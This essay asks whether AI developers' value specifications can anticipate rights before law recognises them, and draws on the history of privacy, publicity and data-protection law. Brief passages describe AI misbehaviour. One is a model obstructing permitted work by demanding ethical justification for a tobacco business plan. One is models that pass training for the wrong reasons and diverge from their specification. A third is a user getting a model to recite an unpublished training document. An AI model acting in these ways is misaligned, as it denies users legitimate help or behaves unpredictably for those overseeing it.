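# Can AI value specifications anticipate norms that law articulates only after harm?

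## What it would mean for a specification to anticipate a right

A value specification is a developer's written account of how its AI model should behave and why, which the developer uses to train the model. OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Parts of these documents deal with interests of users and bystanders that no statute or court yet protects. Legislators and judges have mostly recognised such interests only after a new technology had hurt people, as they did with rights to privacy and rights over one's own image and personal data. Evidence on whether a company can do better is hard to interpret without first defining success.

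A case from 1890 illustrates most of the difficulties. That June, the comic-opera singer Marion Manola was performing at the Broadway Theatre in New York in a role that required tights. Her company's manager, Stevens, and a photographer named Myers took a flash photograph of her from one of the boxes without her consent. The audience booed. Manola told an interviewer that she did not object to wearing tights on stage, which was part of her profession, but that she had a young daughter and did not want the girl to see such pictures in shop windows. Stevens replied that a photograph of her in tights was no different from the performance.

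Manola asked the court to stop the two men from using the photograph. She could describe what they had done to her, but she had no established right to cite. The lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis recorded the outcome in the footnotes to *The Right to Privacy*, their article of December 1890. The court heard only her side, issued a preliminary injunction, and scheduled argument on whether to make it permanent. Nobody appeared to oppose her, so she got her remedy without a judge having to say what right it rested on.

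### Interest, norm and right

Manola's wish to keep the picture out of shop windows was an interest, meaning something that affects how well a person's life goes. An interest is unarticulated when people have not yet named it, demanded its protection or gained a right to it.

The booing is evidence of a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social sanctions keep in place. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri adds a condition, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarises: people prefer to follow such a rule only if they have certain expectations, some about how others will behave and some normative. Those expectations are not yet settled for a new device. Stevens could seriously claim that the camera changed nothing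 because few people had yet had reason to disagree with him.

A legal right needs more than either of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* sets out the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account, on which a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is reason enough to put somebody else under a duty. The right is a legal one when the law treats the person's interest that way. Manola therefore had a legal right only if the law put Stevens under a duty to her, and in June 1890 nobody could say with confidence that it did.

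Codification, or putting a norm into binding law, can happen in a courtroom. In September 1891 a New York judge, O'Brien, considered in *Schuyler v. Curtis* a plan to exhibit a statue of the late Mrs Schuyler at the coming Chicago exposition. She had lived privately, and her family objected. O'Brien admitted that no reported decision went so far in protecting privacy. He then retold Manola's case, quoted Warren and Brandeis at length, and called the extension "an easy step" from earlier decisions. Judges make rights in roughly this way, by arguing that older rules already imply the new one. The encyclopedia's entry on legal rights distinguishes two properties that O'Brien's opinion brings together. A right is justified, as a matter of law, if more general legal norms support it, and valid if a court or legislature has recognised it, so a right can be justified for years without being valid.

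Legislatures act more directly. New York's highest court refused to recognise a right of this kind in 1902, and the state legislature passed a statute the next year. The New York Appellate Division (1914) quoted the statute in a case brought by a professional high diver. Under the statute, anyone who uses a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without that person's written consent commits a misdemeanour. This wording specifies who owes the duty, what they must not do and how they can avoid breaking it.

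Both routes usually begin with a complaint, and most injuries never produce one. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. In its example of asbestosis, shipyard workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Naming happened when they came to see the trouble as an injury, blaming when they held an employer or manufacturer responsible, and claiming when they asked for a remedy. Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most of the others drop out early. Manola went through all the stages within days, probably because she noticed the flash from the theatre box immediately. Courts cannot rule on an injury that nobody notices, so if a value specification can add anything to the law, it is presumably before naming, since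 its writers do not have to wait for a plaintiff.

### How a specification reaches the model

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely, written mainly for human readers. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is written primarily for the model itself, Claude. Large companies are not the only ones to write such texts. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a research team wrote its own constitution with help from several AI agents, closely inspired by Anthropic's.

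A specification's text takes effect during training. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes a 2023 method in which Anthropic gave an AI judge short rules of the form "please choose the response that is ..." and used the judge's choices as feedback to train the model. Anthropic says that Claude now uses the constitution to produce documents that help a model understand it, conversations in which it might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on this material. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values before Anthropic had published it. The document was not in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, so the model must have absorbed it in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*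 applies its constitution earlier, to the pretraining data from which a model first learns language. OpenAI deliberately leaves its training recipe out of the Spec and reports that different kinds of behaviour need different techniques.

A specification, as defined in the previous section, is a set of norms that a company writes for its own product. Publishing it does not by itself give a user or bystander a legal claim. At most, the company has stated a norm that courts or legislatures may later adopt.

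### Three claims that the question runs together

Suppose another New York theatre had put up a notice forbidding anyone to photograph performers without their written consent. A notice put up in 1901 would have come before the statute but well after Manola's case, while one put up in 1889 would have come before both. In either year, the notice would have done performers little good if the ushers let photographers in anyway.

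The same distinctions apply to an AI developer. It may have stated a norm before lawmakers did, or even before the harm was publicly known, which is much harder. Whether its model follows the norm is a separate question. "Anticipation" here means stating a specific norm before the harm it addresses is publicly known. A company that states a norm after the harm but before the law is early, which can still be useful because the law can take years to respond. Thirteen years passed between Manola's photograph and the New York statute.

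Being ahead of the law is the easiest of these to achieve, because a company can borrow a norm that people already hold. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a set of rules from the AI laboratory DeepMind. *Living constitutions* points out that this let Anthropic justify its sources rather than the norms themselves. In its current Spec, OpenAI asks models to follow relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Such an instruction can protect people where no law applies, but only if a relevant norm already exists.

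OpenAI is fairly frank that the Spec can't always get ahead of harm. It compares the Spec to a written constitution, which "cannot anticipate all possible cases", and says real systems of government also need rulings and clarifications as unforeseen issues come up. It usually aims the text about zero to three months ahead of its models' current behavior. It says most revisions respond to public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in company policy, and new capabilities or products. Feedback and noticed problems come after something has gone wrong or at least confused somebody. New capabilities leave the most room for foresight, since a company can write rules for, say, autonomous agents before many people have used one.

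Whether a specification came before a harm also depends on how broadly the harm is described. O'Brien quoted Warren and Brandeis as saying that for years people had felt the law must offer some remedy for the unauthorised circulation of portraits. Even the notice of 1889 came late by that measure, though it might have come first if the harm is secret flash photography of performers. Someone could therefore make a specification look prescient by describing the harm narrowly, or slow by describing it broadly. The fairest rule is probably to describe the harm exactly as narrowly as the norm does, and then look for the first public report of it.

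Both companies admit a gap between what their specifications say and how their models behave. OpenAI explains that training may lag behind a revision of the text or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and that no training process covers every situation. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then go wrong in a new situation. This last failure matters most here because an unforeseen harm, by definition, arises in a new situation. After the October revision, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying Reuters, reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that OpenAI was exploring new training methods.

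### A test, and why hits alone prove nothing

A norm counts as anticipated only if it precedes the harm and meets four other conditions: it is dated, it is specific enough that someone could violate it, people outside the company later accept it, and the model's behaviour reflects it.

The date is usually easy to establish because both companies date their versions, but Weiss's discovery shows that a company may train on a text for some time before publishing it. The best date to use is the earliest one that public evidence supports.

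Most candidates are likely to fail on specificity. OpenAI has a good criterion for it: given a realistic prompt, one reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly complying or not complying. OpenAI notes that "Be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, doubts that the latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec meets this criterion. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so do not teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Anthropic would object to requiring specificity at all. It argues that specific rules can work badly in situations their writers did not foresee, and that a model which understands the reasons behind a principle will generalise better. Anthropic may well be right. But when a model protects someone from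 a harm its makers never imagined, they did not state the norm in advance, so the credit for this valuable result belongs to the training or to the model's judgment.

A norm counts as accepted when it appears in a statute or court ruling, or when people adopt it for their own reasons. Copying is weak evidence of acceptance. For example, the constitution in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is closely inspired by Anthropic's, so a norm that appears in both counts as less than two independent endorsements.

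OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, which now measures model behaviour directly with test scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible, with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that its models have improved broadly over time, but that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. An evaluator who wants to know whether a norm was in force in a given year has to test the model of that year.

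A norm that meets the conditions is a hit, a harm that no norm covered in advance is a miss, and a norm that proved needless or wrong is a false alarm. The count has to include all three, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that over ten years twelve new harms come to light and lead to new law. Company A's document lists a hundred concerns, such as dignity, fairness and trust, each vague enough to have a 2% chance of seeming to fit any given harm by luck. The chance that at least one of them seems to fit a given harm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so Company A can expect to seem to have anticipated about ten of the twelve harms by luck alone. Company B publishes ten norms about as precise as the New York statute, each with a 0.1% chance of fitting a given harm by luck. It can expect about 0.12 matches by luck over the whole decade.

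| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the document | 100 vague concerns | 10 specific norms |
| Harms covered, out of 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Harms that luck alone would cover | about 10.4 | about 0.12 |
| Misses | 2 | 9 |
| Statements that fit no harm | about 78 | 7 |

Company A has more hits than Company B, but they provide no evidence. Company B's three hits are very hard to attribute to chance, even though it missed nine of the twelve harms and wrote seven norms that matched none of them. Only the misses show that Company B would still be a poor guide to the future.

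Real counts will be messier. To list the misses, somebody must first decide what counted as a harm, and Felstiner and his co-authors warn that identifying injuries nobody has perceived requires choosing someone's definition of what is injurious. A list drawn up by the developer would therefore be suspect. False alarms also do harm that is easy to overlook, because a needless norm makes a model obstructive. For example, OpenAI's Spec treats it as a violation if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company and the model demands an ethical justification instead.

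A norm that fits no known harm is not always a false alarm. It may be too soon to tell, since the oldest of these documents date from 2023 and 2024, and New York took thirteen years to act on photographs. The norm may also have prevented the harm. If a developer forbids some conduct and its model complies, that model's users may never suffer the harm, and the rule will look needless. The best check is whether users came to harm with comparable models whose developers wrote no such rule.

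## How privacy and publicity rights followed photography and advertising

The equipment that led to Manola's complaint was still new. Until about 1880, a photographer usually had to coat a glass plate with chemicals, expose it while it was still wet and develop it within minutes, so it was hard to photograph people without their noticing. With factory-made dry plates, photographers no longer had to work so quickly. Flash powder arrived in 1887, and a year later George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a hand-held box camera with enough film for a hundred pictures. The market for such pictures was growing too. American daily newspapers sold fewer than a million copies a day in 1850 and more than eight million in 1890.

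People had objected to unwanted portraits well before the Kodak. When Warren and Brandeis wrote of a long-standing feeling that the law must offer some remedy, they cited legal journals from 1869, 1879 and 1884. They also cited a French press law of 1868 that set a fine of 500 francs for publishing a fact of someone's private life in a periodical, if that person complained. The North Carolina Press Association's *Media Law Handbook* nonetheless calls the legal right to privacy a "uniquely American invention". In 1890, American law lacked an argument that its judges could use.

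### The argument of 1890

Judges prefer to extend old rules, so Warren and Brandeis had to persuade them that the right to privacy already existed. *The Right to Privacy* opens with a history of such extensions. Courts first gave remedies only for physical attacks on people and property. Later they covered the fear of a blow, then noise, smoke and smells, then damage to reputation. Property, once land and cattle, came to include works of art, trade secrets and trademarks. Warren and Brandeis thought the next step was what Judge Thomas Cooley had called the right "to be let alone".

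"The Right to Privacy" first rules out defamation law, which seemed the natural basis for such a right. Defamation law compensates people for damage to their reputations, so it offers little to somebody whom a newspaper has described accurately. English and American judges, unlike Roman ones, also refused to compensate people for hurt feelings alone.

Warren and Brandeis turned to the law on unpublished writing. Courts had long let the writer of a letter or diary stop other people from publishing it, however dull or clumsy it was, and judges usually explained this as the protection of property. Warren and Brandeis tested that explanation on a man whose diary notes that he and his wife dined apart one evening. Nobody who finds the diary may publish the entry, or even the fact it records. The fact is not a literary work, so ownership of the writing cannot explain why the law protects it. Their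 best authority was *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849). Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings for their own amusement, a workman made extra copies, and a man named Strange planned to exhibit them and publish a catalogue. The court forbade both the exhibition and the catalogue, even though the catalogue described the etchings without reproducing them.

Judges had also relied on contract and confidence. In *Pollard v. Photographic Co.* (1888), an English photographer made extra copies of a customer's portrait, some of them as Christmas cards. The court stopped him because he had broken an implied term of their contract. During the argument, Mr Justice North asked what would happen if somebody took the picture "on the sly", as happened to Manola two years later. The customer's own lawyer answered that there would then be nothing to support a contract.

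Warren and Brandeis argued that contract law might have been enough to protect a prudent person when a portrait required a sitter. But a hidden camera let a stranger who had promised nothing inflict the same injury, so the right had to hold against everybody. Since neither property nor contract could explain all the cases, they proposed that the real principle was "an inviolate personality". A judge who accepted this principle could extend the protection that letters already had to people's faces, sayings and domestic lives without making new law.

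Even if property explains the old cases badly, it doesn't follow that personality explains them. The judges may have stretched property a little for sympathetic plaintiffs. The two lawyers did answer one rival explanation, that courts were rewarding intellectual labour, by replying that behaving properly in business and at home can take more effort than writing a book.

The right they proposed did not cover matters of public interest, statements made in court or in legislatures, or facts that the person had already published. They expected judges to leave most spoken gossip alone. Truth and good intentions, however, were no defence. They conceded that it would be difficult to fix the exact line between individual dignity and public welfare "in advance of experience".

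A footnote shows how wrong an advance statement could be. It contains a draft criminal law by William Dunbar, a Boston lawyer. Anyone who printed a statement about another person's private affairs, after that person had asked them in writing not to, could have gone to state prison for up to five years. Dunbar exempted matters of public interest, but a modern American court would almost certainly strike the law down for violating free speech.

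### The flour poster and the insurance advertisement

Some New York trial judges took up the new right quickly. The Supreme Court of Georgia listed their decisions in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905). In 1891, a doctor stopped a mineral-springs company from publishing an unauthorised recommendation under his name. In 1893, a man stopped a newspaper from running his picture in a popularity contest. The Schuyler family won its case against the statue, which O'Brien had considered an easy step, but New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed the decision in 1895, holding that any such right dies with the person.

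In 1902 the same court heard the case of a living plaintiff, Abigail Roberson of Rochester, who was 18 when she sued. Kornstein (2006), in *Judicial Notice*, recounts that she had sat for studio photographs, and that her boyfriend told her a friend of his would make a portrait from them. The Franklin Mills Company then circulated about 25,000 copies of her likeness under the words "Flour of the Family". The copies hung in shops, warehouses and saloons. Roberson said jeers from people who recognised her had made her ill, and she asked for $15,000 and an injunction.

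Roberson lost by four votes to three. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902), Chief Judge Alton Parker reviewed the English cases and found that each rested on property, contract or breach of trust. No great commentator had mentioned a right of privacy, and as far as he could discover, nobody had asserted one before about 1890. He worried more about where the principle would stop. He argued that a right against the unauthorized use of portraits would have to cover written descriptions, then spoken remarks, then insults, until courts faced litigation "bordering upon the absurd". Warren and Brandeis did want to cover written descriptions, but the right they had proposed was narrower on spoken remarks than the one Parker attacked.

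Parker accepted that the poster had distressed Roberson, though he added that others would have enjoyed the compliment. He wrote that, as a remedy, a legislature could "arbitrarily provide" that nobody may use another person's name or picture in advertising without consent. A statute can stop at advertising, but a court that decides on principle has to apply that principle in later cases. This distinction seems to me the best part of his opinion, and it matters for AI developers.

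Like a legislature, a company writing rules for its own product can adopt a narrow rule without defending everything that the reason for the rule might imply.

Judge John Gray dissented. He conceded that nobody could do much about the taking of instantaneous photographs, which he regarded as part of social evolution, but he distinguished this from their commercial use. He compared Roberson's face to an unpublished literary work. He argued that any value her face had was "hers exclusively", and that advertisers could not use it without her permission.

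The press attacked the decision so fiercely that another judge in the majority, Denis O'Brien (not the O'Brien of the statue case), defended it in a law review five months later. He argued that regulating such advertising might do more harm than good, and that anyone who wanted a new law should ask the legislature. The legislature passed one at its next session. Besides the criminal provision, the law let victims sue for an injunction and damages. Gandhi notes that Roberson never received compensation. When Parker ran for president in 1904 and claimed a right not to be photographed in comfortable attitudes, she wrote to remind him that "you have no such right as that which you assert". The *New York Times* put her letter on its front page.

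Georgia reached the opposite result in 1905, without a statute. Paolo Pavesich, an artist, found his photograph in a life insurance advertisement in an Atlanta newspaper, beside a picture of an ill-dressed, sickly man. The captions presented Pavesich as having bought life insurance and the other man as having gone without it. Pavesich had no policy with the insurer and had never endorsed it. He sued for $25,000, and the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously held that he had a case for both libel and invasion of privacy.

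Justice Cobb, who wrote the opinion, accepted Parker's reading of the precedents but disagreed with him about what the lack of a direct precedent meant. Cobb held that a court may not create a new principle, but may apply an old one to a new instance, even if centuries have passed without such a case. He then looked for the old principle outside the cases on letters and etchings. Roman law had treated it as an outrage to follow a respectable woman about, or to shout at someone until a crowd gathered. English law had punished eavesdroppers, and American constitutions forbade unreasonable searches. Cobb also derived privacy from personal liberty, reasoning that people who are free to show themselves in public must be free to withdraw. He thought precedents were missing because earlier judges had stretched old principles to avoid recognizing a new one, and that this stretching was itself an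 innovation.

Cobb did not share Parker's fear of litigation, since many established rights have unclear limits. He predicted that American lawyers would one day marvel that eminent judges had ever denied a right of privacy. Most states eventually followed Georgia, but New York did not. In 2000, its Court of Appeals still cited *Roberson* for the proposition that the state has no common-law right of privacy.

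Because New York's rule is narrow, the legislature has had to amend it repeatedly. It added protection for a person's voice in 1995 and a right that lasts 40 years after death in 2020, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap. Georgia's broad principle could cover new cases without amendment, but it gave advertisers and editors less warning of what it prohibited.

### Wiretaps, and a forecast

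Brandeis returned to the subject of privacy in 1928 as a US Supreme Court justice. Roy Olmstead ran a large liquor-smuggling business in Seattle during Prohibition. For almost half a year, federal agents tapped telephone lines that he and his associates used, without a warrant, as Milestone Documents' *Louis D. Brandeis* recounts. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Olmstead v. United States*, Chief Justice Taft (1928) wrote for a five-justice majority that the agents had searched nothing, because they had entered no house or office and taken no physical object.

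In his dissent, Brandeis used much the same method as in 1890. He argued that when the drafters wrote the amendment, a government that wanted someone's secrets had to use force, such as breaking into a house. The drafters named the intrusions they knew, but their purpose was to protect privacy, and he argued that judges should apply that purpose to whatever means the government later acquired. He forecast that the government might one day reproduce papers in court without taking them from their drawer, and show a jury the most intimate events of a home. Advances in psychology might even expose a person's unexpressed beliefs.

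Brandeis's objection to wiretapping was early at best. Washington, where the agents worked, had made it a crime in 1909, and the Bill of Rights Institute notes that many other states also prohibited it. His forecast is more impressive, because nobody in 1928 could copy the contents of a closed drawer from outside. In 2014, the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the contents of an arrested person's mobile phone, which is close to the situation he described. But the norm he proposed was much vaguer. He wanted judges to treat any unjustified government intrusion on privacy as a violation, whatever the means, and that would fit almost any surveillance device. The dissent probably deserves partial credit for anticipation, more for the danger it described than for the rule it proposed.

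Congress restricted the interception and disclosure of telephone calls in 1934, but the constitutional rule did not change until *Katz v. United States* in 1967. FBI agents had attached a listening and recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth. Justice Stewart (1967) recounts that they overheard Katz passing betting information from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. The Court held that the agents had needed a warrant even though the device had not penetrated the wall, but it declined to read the Fourth Amendment as a general right to privacy.

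Justice Harlan, agreeing with the result, proposed the test that later courts adopted, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to regard the expectation as reasonable. The second condition is hard to apply to new technology because people may not yet have settled expectations about a device. If officials use it widely before a case reaches court, people may come to expect the intrusion.

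Justice Black dissented, arguing that the amendment's drafters had aimed at break-ins and the seizure of belongings. He said they knew about eavesdropping and could have prohibited it if they had wanted to. In *Pavesich*, Cobb had used the old offence of eavesdropping as evidence that the law already recognised privacy. The history of eavesdropping could support either conclusion, so the result of reasoning from existing principle depended a good deal on who was doing it.

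### How publicity separated from privacy

A right to be let alone suited Roberson, who wanted her picture off the walls, but it is a poor fit for celebrities, who more often want to be paid for the use of theirs. The difference became important in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). Haelan had paid baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs with its gum, and its rival Topps obtained permission from some of the same players. Topps argued that New York's privacy statute protected only feelings, so a player who signed with Haelan had merely promised not to sue, and Haelan had acquired no right it could enforce against another company.

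Judge Jerome Frank, writing for a federal appeals court, disagreed. He held that people have what he called a "right of publicity", separate from privacy, in the publicity value of their photographs, and that they can grant it exclusively to somebody else. He observed that many prominent people would feel deprived if advertisers stopped paying them for exposure.

Privacy law was by then rather disordered, and in 1956 another federal judge compared it to a "haystack in a hurricane". In 1960, the legal scholar William Prosser sorted several hundred decisions into four separate torts, or civil wrongs:

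- intruding on a person's seclusion or private affairs
- publicly disclosing embarrassing private facts
- placing a person in a false light before the public
- appropriating a person's name or likeness for one's own advantage

Prosser thought the four privacy torts had little in common beyond the phrase "to be let alone". He classified Roberson and Pavesich as appropriation, a separate category from the newspaper gossip that had most troubled Warren and Brandeis.

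The US Supreme Court considered the right of publicity in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). In 1972, a television reporter filmed Hugo Zacchini's human cannonball act at an Ohio fair against his wishes, and the station broadcast the whole act, about fifteen seconds long. Five of the nine justices held that the constitutional protection of the press did not shield the station from liability. They reasoned that showing the entire act threatened Zacchini's living, and compared his claim to patents and copyrights, which reward people for producing work that the public enjoys.

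On the standard account, the right of publicity began in 1953 because privacy law could not protect famous people's commercial interests. In *The Right of Publicity* (2018), the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman objects that this date is about half a century too late. Courts had been protecting people against unauthorised commercial use of their identities since the early privacy cases, and some of the successful plaintiffs were famous. Thomas Edison, for example, won an injunction in 1907 against a company that used his name and picture to sell a medicine. In Rothman's view, the right changed later, when courts began to treat it as property that could be transferred away from the person.

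The older opinions mostly support her. Gray had already written in 1902 that the value of Roberson's face belonged to Roberson until she granted it to someone else. New York still keeps its right of publicity inside its privacy statute and recognises no separate common-law version, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *New York Right of Publicity Law*. But *Haelan* gave the buyer of an exclusive licence a new claim against third parties.

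### Known interests without a remedy

The delays depend heavily on the starting date, so the table gives two for portraits, one measured from the invention of photography and one from the hand-held camera.

| Interest | Technology | Early complaint | Clear statement | Enforceable right | Years between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over use of one's portrait | Photography, 1839 | 1869 | 1890 | 1903, New York, for advertising and trade | 30, 21, 13 |
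| The same, for pictures taken secretly | Kodak, 1888 | 1890 | 1890 | 1903, with the same limit | 2, 0, 13 |
| Telephone calls free of warrantless police listening | Telephone, 1876 | By 1909 | 1928 | 1967 | 33, 19, 39 |
| A transferable right in one's commercial image | Picture cards and advertising, 1880s | 1891 | 1902 | 1953 | About 10, 11, 51 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The complaints are early recorded ones, and others may have come before them. The 1934 statute gave telephone users some protection long before *Katz*. If Rothman is right, most of the 51 years in the last row disappear, because people could already control the commercial use of their image under privacy law and lacked only the power to transfer that control.

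In every row, somebody had named the interest long before it became an enforceable right. Manola could explain what she objected to, and Roberson's neighbours understood the poster and jeered at it. Baseball players were already selling the use of their photographs when Topps argued that no saleable right existed. An organisation that adopted each norm when someone first stated it clearly could therefore have been at least a decade ahead of the law without unusual foresight.

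Court records are a biased sample, though, because unnoticed injuries never reach a judge. The records therefore don't show how often photography or the telephone harmed people in ways the victims never named.

Warren and Brandeis in 1890, and Brandeis alone in 1928, reached a norm well before the law did. Both times the method was to take an existing protection, ask what it was for, and apply the answer to a new device. This works best when the device causes an old injury in a new way. The etchings case contained most of what a judge needed to deal with a hidden camera, but someone still had to recognize the threat from cameras. When Warren and Brandeis wrote about it in 1890, newspapers had already reported Manola's case.

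The method was also much less reliable for judging how far a norm should extend. Warren and Brandeis called the unauthorised portrait the "simplest case" and thought press discussion of private life was more important. New York's legislature protected people's portraits but did not restrict gossip. A newspaper owner who had adopted the whole programme in 1890, including Dunbar's bill, would have been early in protecting people like Roberson but would also have supported prison for editors who printed accurate gossip.

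## Data protection, and laws passed before the harm

Legislators acted much sooner on computerised records than they had on cameras. Between 1970 and 1974, the German state of Hesse, Sweden and the United States passed laws on how organisations collect, use, store and share information about people, a field of law now called data protection. Few people could yet show that a computer file had harmed them, so these laws are probably the best historical evidence that a norm can come before the harm.

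### The databank that nobody built

In April 1965, a committee of American economists proposed a national data center to store federal statistics and open them to researchers. Twenty agencies then held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes, according to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013). Edgar Dunn, a government consultant, backed the plan that December. He thought the center's main value would be in linking records from different files.

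Linking alarmed Congress. Time magazine reported that Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired a House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy, saw the centre as a "computerized fact vampire". Gallagher accepted that its supporters did not want dossiers on individuals, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as officials kept adding information. He predicted errors in the data, technical faults, misuse by staff and by outsiders with remote access, and broken promises of confidentiality.

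The supporters had hardly considered any of this. Dunn later called his scant treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight" and said he had assumed everybody in federal statistics took confidentiality for granted. In their defence, Herman Miller of the Census Bureau reasonably pointed out in 1968 that there had not been a single scandal over the misuse of census records. That August, Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until someone worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

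Gallagher warned of the harm before it happened, but stopping the centre did little about the practice he feared. *Look* magazine observed in 1968 that agencies that could match each other's files already had, in effect, a data centre. According to *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the hearings also treated the state as the main threat and so paid less attention to private companies.

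### Hesse and Sweden

Hesse passed the world's first data protection law on 7 October 1970. It covered only the state government's files and created a commissioner to keep unauthorised people from seeing, altering or destroying them. The commissioner also had to watch whether computers shifted power between branches of government. American officials who studied the law in 1973 thought it protected the state's data more than its people. The commissioner stopped the release of criminal records to a private research centre, but he only learned that a university clinic had a computer when a newspaper reported a fire there. According to the City of Wiesbaden, Hesse extended the commissioner's remit beyond public bodies only in 2011.

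Sweden's Data Act of 1973 covered private companies too, and was prompted by a real incident. Swedish law lets anyone see most official documents. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) describes how a company used this rule to microfilm a housing authority's records, put them on a computer and offer the data for sale. The records contained details that applicants had given the authority in good faith. Kurt Hugosson, a member of parliament who had run Gothenburg's statistics office, raised the case in 1967 and later asked for an inquiry.

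The inquiry attracted little public interest until the census of October 1970. The questions were much like those of 1960 and 1965, but this time newspapers attacked the census fiercely. Critics feared that officials would link files through personal code numbers and sell the results. The public seems to have been calmer. Statistics Sweden, which had run the census and so had an interest in the answer, surveyed people that autumn. Only 13% of respondents said they had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, although 35% saw a risk that the data would leak.

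Parliament adopted the Data Act in April 1973. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised file on people needed permission from a new Data Inspection Board, and people gained the right to see their data and have errors corrected. Members of parliament called the law a first step and correctly expected that they would have to revise it. Seipel (1996), in *Comments on the EC Data Protection Directive*, found that its central concept, the "file", fitted relational databases and global networks badly. The right to have data erased made little sense for a digitised photograph in which some people wanted to stay and others did not. The Act also did not cover paper files.

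The Act's most obvious excess was requiring permission for harmless lists as well as dangerous ones. In 1982 Sweden replaced individual permits with a simpler licence for most files. But the Act did not slow computerisation much. Ilshammar describes it as a compromise that restricted access to personal data "at least on paper" while the files kept growing.

### Five principles, and how much harm lay behind them

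The most influential early text was a report. In 1972, the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) appointed a committee to study computerised records about people. Willis Ware, a computer researcher at the RAND Corporation, was its chairman by the time it reported. Most members felt no urgency at first. They changed their minds after hearing more than a hundred witnesses, and in 1973 they published the HEW Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems' *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. It proposed a legal code built on five principles of fair information practice:

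- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend records about themselves.
- An organisation that keeps personal data must make sure they are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

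The committee reviewed the fears common to industrial countries, such as linked dossiers and rigid decisions by distant bureaucracies, and found little sign that any of them had come true "on a noticeable scale". A Canadian task force had also found that few people had suffered an intrusion on their privacy through computers.

Smaller harms were already happening. The National Driver Register, a federal list of people whose driving licences had been withdrawn, helped states catch applicants who hid a ban. Because searching was cheap, most states checked every applicant. The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which clerks cut to about 500 probable ones, and the operators thought a quarter of those were wrong. So around 125 people a day might have had to prove that they had never had a licence withdrawn, and at least one state put the whole burden of proof on them. In California,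 drivers were suing the police over computer errors, most of which arose when a police force failed to report that it had recovered a stolen car or cancelled a warrant.

The principle on correcting records was early, in this report's sense, because people had already suffered from false records. The principle against reusing personal information for new purposes without consent is a better example of anticipation, because the committee wrote it when it thought that hardly any organisation outside government could yet compile dossiers from unrelated systems.

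Its members also asked why courts had not acted. They suggested that perhaps nobody had been hurt enough to sue. But they added that a person refused a job or a loan might never discover that a record was the cause, and that someone who did could seldom prove enough financial loss to justify a lawsuit. They concluded that legislatures would have to write the rules.

The committee's principles held up better than its forecasts. It expected "no dramatic breakthroughs" in computing over the next few years and thought the cost of linking files would remain a barrier. Data brokers now routinely link files to build profiles. The principle on using data for new purposes still applies to them because it depends on what someone does with the data, whatever machine they use. Sweden's permission rule was designed for separate files and became outdated much faster. Anyone writing a value specification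 for AI has a similar choice between describing today's product and describing what an organisation owes the person.

The principles regulated what happened to a record but, as the committee admitted, gave no basis for deciding which facts an organisation should collect. In 1972, a British committee had already recommended that organisations hold only the minimum information they needed and set a date for deleting it.

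### From the Privacy Act to the GDPR

Congress enacted much of the American code in the Privacy Act of 1974, shortly after the Watergate scandal made government files a political issue. Federal agencies had to tell people why they were asking for information and let them inspect and correct their records, "whether in computers or on cards" (Creative Computing, 1976). The Act even required some foresight, since agencies had to guard records against "any anticipated threats or hazards" (quoted in the trade publication EDP Analyzer, 1976), a phrase that closely follows the HEW committee's draft.

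Ware's committee had wanted the code to cover private organisations too, but Congress limited the Act to federal agencies. The Act also let an agency share records for a "routine use" that the agency itself had announced, provided the use was compatible with the original purpose. This exception considerably weakened the principle on new purposes.

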